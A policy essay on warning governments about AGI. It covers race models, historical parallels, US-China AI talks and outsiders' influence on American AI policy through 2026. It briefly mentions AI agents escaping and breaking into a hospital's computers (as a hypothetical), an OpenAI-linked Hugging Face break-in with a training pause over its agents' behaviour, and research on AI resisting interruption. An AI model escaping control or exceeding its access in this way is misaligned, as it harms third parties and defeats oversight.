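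Herd saw large advantages in government control. It would probably mean fewer AGI projects, and so fewer chances for a reckless team to lose control of its system or a malicious one to misuse it. He thought governments were usually more patient than companies. The United States and China might even cooperate to keep AGI from everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons while competing with each other.

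On the other hand, government control could give a few dangerous people enormous power. It could also turn a race between companies into one between states that distrust each other and have sometimes fought. A state might then rush out an AGI it could not control, or a crisis between states might escalate to nuclear war. Herd did not decide which arguments were stronger, and wanted people who worry about AGI to work this out before they lobbied for government control.

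He expected national security officials to notice AGI's potential before most politicians, whether or not outsiders pointed it out. If he is right, a warning mainly affects when the government acts. Acting early could let officials limit the number of projects while there are still few, but it could also give a military programme a head start.

It is hard to tell a government only that AI is dangerous or only that it is useful. A researcher who shows officials that a model can break into a bank's computers has shown them both a danger and something the NSA might want to use.

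It seems possible to discuss the dangers with officials without asking for a crash programme. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol, including two members of Congress. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants doubted a Manhattan Project for AI would work. They preferred steps that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as rehearsing a loss of control and giving companies a safe way to report incidents. The organisers chose the subject and the guests, so the meeting is weak evidence of what a typical official would conclude.

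Several participants also argued that companies were driving the race and governments were responding to them. If so, keeping quiet would not have prevented a race, but it might have kept militaries out for longer.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

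The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. For example, a safety level of 0.4 means a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

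If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends on only two numbers: the enmity, and the lead, which here means the gap in capability between the top two teams. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead, and that is also about what it can expect to gain, since its AI would work with that probability. If it accepts second place instead, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if:

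*s* − lead > *s* × (1 − enmity)

This simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety to lead ÷ enmity and still win, but above that level the second team will cut corners to overtake it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader takes complete precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team can expect a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes (0.4 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to take the extra risk. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could overtake with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

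| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, while halving the lead raises it to 80%.

The model's most surprising result is that the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting precautions, and if it was going to win anyway, cutting them only makes disaster more likely. Two teams that learn they are nearly level each have a strong reason to cut precautions.

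More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams, the same three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

### What outsiders could change

Different kinds of public-sector engagement would affect different parts of the model.

| Quantity | Engagement that could reduce the risk | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Pressing for better protection of model weights, or for export controls | The country that is behind may become more hostile |
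| Enmity | Encouraging talks, joint projects and promises to share the benefits | Officials may stop guarding against theft |
| Number of teams | Encouraging developers to merge | A government may start a project of its own and add a team |
| Gain from cutting corners | Steering research funds towards methods that are hard to speed up by skipping precautions | Developers may ignore methods that are slower |
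| Information | Publishing or restricting what is known about each team's progress | Teams may discover that they are nearly level, or secrecy may increase distrust |

Alerting a government to AI's power could do harm by adding a military programme to the race, or by persuading officials that losing would be intolerable, which would increase enmity. If the lead stayed at 0.2 and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would go from 60% to 80%.

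Export controls have mixed effects. Suppose they increase the American lead over China from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety stays at 0.4 because both rose by half. The controls improve safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity, and nobody knows how to measure either well enough to say whether it does.

The model cannot show what a warning about danger would achieve, because it assumes every team already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Real governments and companies do not know this. If they underestimate the risk, a convincing warning could make them more careful even if the lead and the enmity stayed the same. The model also leaves out laws. A safety rule that applied to every team would raise the winner's safety directly, but an American law would not cover a Chinese team.

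### Newer models

Armstrong and colleagues also simplified their model by giving all teams the same enmity and letting each choose its safety level only once. The team with the highest score always won, and only the winner could cause a disaster. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, and their results change the advice about information and leads.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model of the race, so a state that is behind may still win. They found that unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, which reverses part of the earlier result. Some states still discover that they are close and cut corners on safety, but more discover that they are far apart and compete less. They also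 found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too.

A large lead is not always safe either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger lead in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A hostile state that is far behind has less to lose by using a technology before it is safe.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two companies that can change speed as the race goes on. Each company can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If either company's models get ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

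Suppose safety research advances at 60% of the companies' top speed, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant whenever models are ahead of safety research. Both companies then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if that risk is above 4% a year, which is the 40% of top speed they would give up multiplied by the 10% growth. Each might still be tempted to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. At risks in between, either can last, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

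This gives outsiders a better reason to talk about danger. If companies are racing because they underestimate the risk, good evidence of that risk could move them towards pacing. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about the harm to society. A government might therefore be easier to persuade than a company if it cares about its citizens, but might not be if it cares mostly about beating its rival.

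They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. The 2013 model seems to contradict this because its teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close just tempts them to cut corners. When teams can respond later, being able to see a rival's progress helps deter cheating. Outside inspectors are therefore most useful when developers have already agreed to slow down.

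Levin and Maas worried about governments sprinting to AGI, yet they wanted public measures of how close it was. They recognised that such measures might prompt a sprint, but thought it more dangerous for states to guess in private. They also warned that a government could suddenly become unwilling to cooperate once it thought a sprint would work. This is a reason to seek agreements early, while few officials believe that AGI is within reach.

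These models show how incentives might work under stated assumptions. Their percentages are not forecasts, and we can't learn from any of them how a real president would react to a warning.

### The letter to Roosevelt

The most famous warning of this kind is the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Leo Szilárd, the physicist who drafted most of it, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In Herd's terms, it was a message about power, and the rivalry with Germany made it more urgent.

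Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, but for two years the government did little but fund small research projects. It changed course largely because of British work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most scientists had assumed. A British government committee took up their work and concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt backed a much larger effort that October, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

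The American government would probably have acted without Einstein's letter, because the British were going to share their findings anyway. The letter may have saved some months by getting research started, and even a short delay could have mattered, since the first bomb was ready only weeks before the war ended. This history suggests that no single warning was essential when several scientists had noticed the same possibility. It does not show that warnings are useless, because Frisch and Peierls were also outsiders warning a government.

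Einstein's case also shows how little control people have over a warning once they have given it. The Army refused him the security clearance he would have needed to work on the bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the American project continued. In 1947 Einstein told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb", a remark that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote.

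### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

A closer parallel to AI began in 1982, when Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year civilian programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The following year the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

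DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, its $100-million-a-year AI programme. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

DARPA would probably have funded something similar without Japan, because it had supported AI research since the 1960s and had its own military uses in mind. But fear of Japan made it easier to ask Congress for a large new programme. So the warning seems to have affected the size and timing of the American effort more than whether it happened. It also helped turn a civilian Japanese project into a reason for American military spending, even though the two countries were allies.

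The race did little harm, mostly because neither side got near its goal. Japan's project ended without producing the thinking machines it had promised, and DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. Money now buys progress in AI more reliably, so the same response today could speed up a project that succeeds. Levin and Maas point out that even if nine out of ten government sprints are premature, the tenth could succeed.

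### Washington and Beijing start talking

Alarm about AI can also bring rivals together. American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks about its dangers in California in 2023. When officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

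Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in the spring of 2026.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because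 he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was not an attack. But the channel would not slow development. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

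Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of the written statements from the meeting mention that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Alarm had led the two governments to talk, but it had not reduced the competition between them.

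Outsiders probably did not start the talks about a channel with China. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, but officials had been discussing the channel since at least May. The letter could still have encouraged the officials to finish the agreement.

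Outsiders may have more influence over whether the channel works. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. People who want to warn officials about AI without encouraging them to race could start by campaigning for that reporting requirement.

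## What past government openings and protests achieved

Outsiders have tried to influence American AI policy since at least 2016. Some answered invitations from officials, while others organised protests, drafted bills or signed open letters. To judge how much they achieved, it helps to compare what changed with what they asked for and with what would probably have happened without them.

### The White House workshops of 2016

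In May 2016 the Obama White House announced four public workshops on AI and a new federal subcommittee to follow the subject. The workshop topics were law and governance, AI for social good, safety and control, and near-term social and economic effects (Inside Privacy, 2016). The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, also asked for written comments and received 161.

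People worried about AGI had most reason to attend the safety workshop, which OSTP held with Carnegie Mellon University in June, but the organisers were thinking mainly of nearer-term problems. Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke about how people might lose control of AI, but one attendee recalled that nobody asked him about it in the discussion afterwards. Someone asked John Launchbury of DARPA whether countries in an AI arms race should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". The audience laughed, and he said they should go fast and secure.

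OSTP received written comments from both sides of the argument. Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted researchers to learn to look for ways their systems might fail, as computer security experts do. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford named four research topics ready for funding, including how to stop an AI from resisting interruption. But the US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted to keep doomsday scenarios out of serious policy discussions.

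MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes these comments and OSTP's October report. The officials mostly agreed with the sceptics about AGI. They thought it was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." But they recommended research on longer-term capabilities, cited a MIRI paper on past AI predictions, and discussed the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also included workshop participants' suggested signs that AGI was approaching, such as a robot that could do the full range of housework. MIRI called the result "very promising".

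Some of this survived changes of administration. The research plan that the White House published with the report covered long-term safety. The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019 and the Biden administration updated it in 2023, and both kept safety and security as one of its main strategies. However, the plan guided only government research and put no duties on companies.

Most of this would probably have happened without MIRI or Bostrom. Ed Felten, a White House technology official, had thought of holding a safety workshop the year before, and *Concrete Problems* had co-authors at Google whom officials would have noticed anyway. The outsiders were clearly heard, and they may also have helped get long-term research into the text, but it is hard to tell without an earlier draft.

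### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping to build software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System. That April, several thousand employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

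The protesters got much of what they wanted. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google could still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment. That October it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

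Google would almost certainly have continued working on Maven without the protest. Leaked emails suggested that some of its staff expected the project to grow to as much as $250 million in business a year. The protest is therefore the clearest case here of outsiders changing what a developer did, and the change cost the company potential business.

The Pentagon kept Maven going with other contractors. Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2025 its main Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion. The replaceability argument predicts this, but nobody knows how much time the Pentagon lost by switching, or whether Google would have insisted on more safeguards than Palantir did.

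Google's restraint also ended. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives said that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition. By May 2026 Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The promise had lasted six years and eight months, a long time for a company under commercial pressure to leave that work to its competitors. But employees had no way to enforce it, and they had learned that they could be fired for protesting, because in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

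There is no sign that the protest against Project Maven affected who will build transformative AI first. The project's software recognised objects in video, and the contract was far too small to affect how much Google could spend on research.

### Ten thousand comments on a plan

In February 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 responses in under six weeks, more than 60 times as many as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy received in 2016. Most came from individuals, many of whom objected to companies training AI on writers' and artists' work without permission.

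The White House published the plan that July. Organisations' requests are easier to compare with the plan than individuals' requests, because organisations tended to ask for specific policies.

| Who asked | Request | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding |
| OpenAI and Google | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Nothing, though Trump supported the idea in a speech |
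| Anthropic | Government tests of models for national security risks | A government centre should evaluate frontier models for such risks |
| Anthropic | Stronger controls on chip exports | Better enforcement, and ways to check where chips are |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Faster construction of power supplies and data centres | Quicker permits and more electricity |
| Future of Life Institute | Compulsory off-switches and a halt to uncontrollable AI | No halt, but research on how to understand and control AI |

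The companies seem to have done well, but the overlap with their requests does not show that officials followed their advice. In January, before the call for comment, Trump had made it federal policy to increase America's dominance in AI. Officials who wanted that would have favoured more data centres whatever OpenAI wrote.

Outsiders' influence on the plan is also uncertain. Several safety groups had asked for research on understanding and controlling AI, and the plan put DARPA in charge of a programme on it. The groups may have influenced this passage, but Anthropic was also interested in the subject, and an army has its own reasons to want AI it can control. The artists may have helped to keep a copyright exemption out of the plan, but courts were already hearing cases on the question, which gave officials a good reason not to address it.

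A specific request seems to have a chance when it fits what officials already want. The Future of Life Institute asked for a halt, which contradicted the plan's purpose, and the plan contains nothing like it.

### State laws in California and Illinois

Outsiders had more success in California, though it took two attempts. In 2024, groups including the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm sponsored a bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Legislators passed the bill despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

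Newsom then asked a group of academics how the state should deal with frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and, after taking public comments, a final report in June. It recommended that companies disclose more, report incidents and let independent experts test their models. Wiener used their work to expand a second bill, which Newsom signed that September. In Kingdon's terms, campaigners had a proposal ready when the politics changed, but it was milder than their first.

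The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, protect employees who raise concerns and send the quarterly reports on internal use. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, a small sum for businesses of this size. A July 2025 version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

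At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many of the companies had already promised to publish safety plans. For them, the law mostly turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. That matters because a company can easily withdraw a promise, as Google's experience shows. The duties to report incidents and internal risks went further than most companies' promises.

Without campaigners, California might eventually have passed a law like this, since Wiener was interested in the subject and the public was increasingly worried, but probably not by 2025. The law also affected New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul had the state's AI safety bill rewritten to resemble California's before she signed it in December 2025.

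An Illinois law that took effect on the same day as California's prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate when they hire, promote or dismiss people, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. It may protect many people, but passing an AI law does not necessarily affect the race to transformative AI, and this one regulates employers without restricting what frontier developers train.

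### A letter from inside the companies

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results.

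The letter gained 1,293 signatories within days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others, also signed. At the 2016 workshop, Amodei had said it was too early to work directly on the dangers of AGI. He now runs a frontier developer, so the letter came partly from insiders, although most of the signatories had no such power.

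Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. This probably attracted people who disagreed about how urgent the danger was. It also made the request easy to misunderstand, and CNN's headline said the employees were calling for a slowdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably to the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google had not answered by the time of publication. Supporting the letter required no action from the companies, since it asked the government to act.

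The government's position was less encouraging. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, argued in October that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This is a good objection to America slowing down alone. The signatories shared this worry, so they wanted tools that several countries could use together.

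The letter may have had a less direct effect. Schulman signed because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who wants to slow down may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and the letter showed that over a thousand colleagues felt much the same. Knowing this could make an agreement easier if restraint depends partly on what each company expects the others to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

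OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Both would probably have happened without the letter, because OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behaviour and Amodei was already worried enough to sign. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that controlling the pace badly could make things worse.

### The Super Intelligence Force

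On paper, the Super Intelligence Force is the widest opening the Trump administration has offered to outsiders. Trump's announcement on 4 October gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, as well as AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to report to the president on risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government.

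That would be close to the incident-reporting rule that an American channel with China needs, so outsiders who want one have an obvious place to send their arguments. They might also find some sympathy there, since Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, and he was interested in independent audits that officials could check.

But the force has started with industry. Its two listed outside participants are David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. Zuckerberg and Huang sit on that council and run two of the companies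 whose products it will study. Clayton said after the meeting that the force was "in dialogue with those frontier labs".

On 3 December members of the force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

- By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor whether its models behave as intended.
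- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These dates make the accord more specific, and outsiders will be able to check whether companies meet some of them. But the commitments remain voluntary. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the force a role in enforcing them.

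The force's mandate mentions consumer, public-interest and religious groups, but its dealings with them have so far been much less visible than those with the companies, which have agreed on dates with the government. Officials may have met the other groups privately, or may plan to before they finish the report in early 2027.

Democrats doubted that the force would do much. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether he would have the authority to set standards or review models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since set up its own task force to advise on AI laws "without burdensome regulation". An outsider who wants binding rules would have to persuade officials to change direction, which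 is harder than helping them write something they already want.

### Results by level of influence

The table shows how far each attempt got. "No sign" means that there is no good public evidence of an effect.

| Case | Being heard | Changing an official text | Changing what a developer does | Changing who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House workshops, 2016 | Yes | Perhaps, on long-term research | No sign | No sign |
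| Google employees' protest, 2018 | Yes, by their company | No sign in government; Google changed its own policy | Yes, for almost seven years | No sign |
| AI Action Plan comments, 2025 | Some organisations probably were | Perhaps, on research into controlling AI | No sign | No sign |
| California's law, in force since 2026 | Yes | Yes, after a veto and with weaker terms | Yes, on disclosure and reporting | No sign |
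| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes | No sign yet | No clear sign; two companies expressed support | No sign |
| Super Intelligence Force, to December 2026 | Companies yes; others are in its mandate | Not yet; its report is due in early 2027 | Companies agreed dates, with no sign that outsiders influenced them | No sign |

The optimists were right that people without much money can get officials to listen. MIRI was a small nonprofit in 2016, and officials cited its work. California also fits their prediction that a proposal will succeed if it is ready when the politics changes. But the proposal there succeeded only after a veto, a year's delay and the loss of the audits, so "regularly" looks too hopeful.

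Sceptics can point to the federal cases of 2016 and 2025, when outsiders got at most some wording about research, which placed little burden on companies and security agencies. The Pentagon also replaced Google on Maven, and later found other suppliers when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions. But sceptics expected changes in companies' behaviour to be brief, and one such change lasted almost seven years.

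According to the middle view, outsiders would do best on testing, disclosure and security and worst on military use, and changes would last longer when rivals had to make them too. The texts support the first prediction fairly well. Google's case fits the second, since the company acted alone and eventually gave up its promise. California's law covers all the large developers, but it has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to say that it has lasted, and Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

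None of the cases shows outsiders changing who is ahead in the race to build transformative AI. Most of them were not trying to, so the cases give sceptics of outside influence less support than they seem to. A campaign over chip exports would be a fairer test, because a government decision on exports can directly affect the lead.

### Why these cases cannot prove cause

Six cases are too few to establish how often outsiders succeed, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because many people took part or because something happened afterwards. Failures can go unnoticed, like the thousands of comments on the Action Plan that presumably had no effect. So can successes, for example when a researcher persuades a congressional aide to delete a harmful sentence and neither of them mentions it.

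Events can also follow a campaign without resulting from it. The Hugging Face break-in made OpenAI more cautious, probably helped *Pacing the Frontier* attract signatures, and gave the White House a reason to want an accord. The break-in could explain the letter's support as well as the pause and the accord, so the dates alone don't show that the letter produced either one.

In February 2019, Microsoft employees protested against a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Their demands were much like those of Google's staff, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept the contract and said the company would not withhold technology from elected governments. So a protest is not enough by itself. Google's staff may have succeeded because several thousand signed, while at most a few hundred signed at Microsoft in the first days. They may also have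 succeeded because Google had less military business to lose, or because its leaders were already uneasy. One comparison is not enough to separate these explanations.

Some effects appear too many years later to trace. A young official who attended the safety workshop in 2016 might remember it when writing a rule in 2027, but it would be hard to prove whether the workshop affected the rule.

Better evidence would come from documents that show officials changing their minds. The successive versions of California's bill show exactly when the audits disappeared, but not who got them removed. Emails and interviews with the people who wrote the bill might. With the Super Intelligence Force, this kind of evidence can be collected from the start. If public-interest groups publish their requests before its report comes out, anyone can compare them with the October charter and the final text. If the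 report includes a new recommendation that appears in a group's submission, but not in the charter or the companies' proposals, that would be much better evidence of influence than another meeting.
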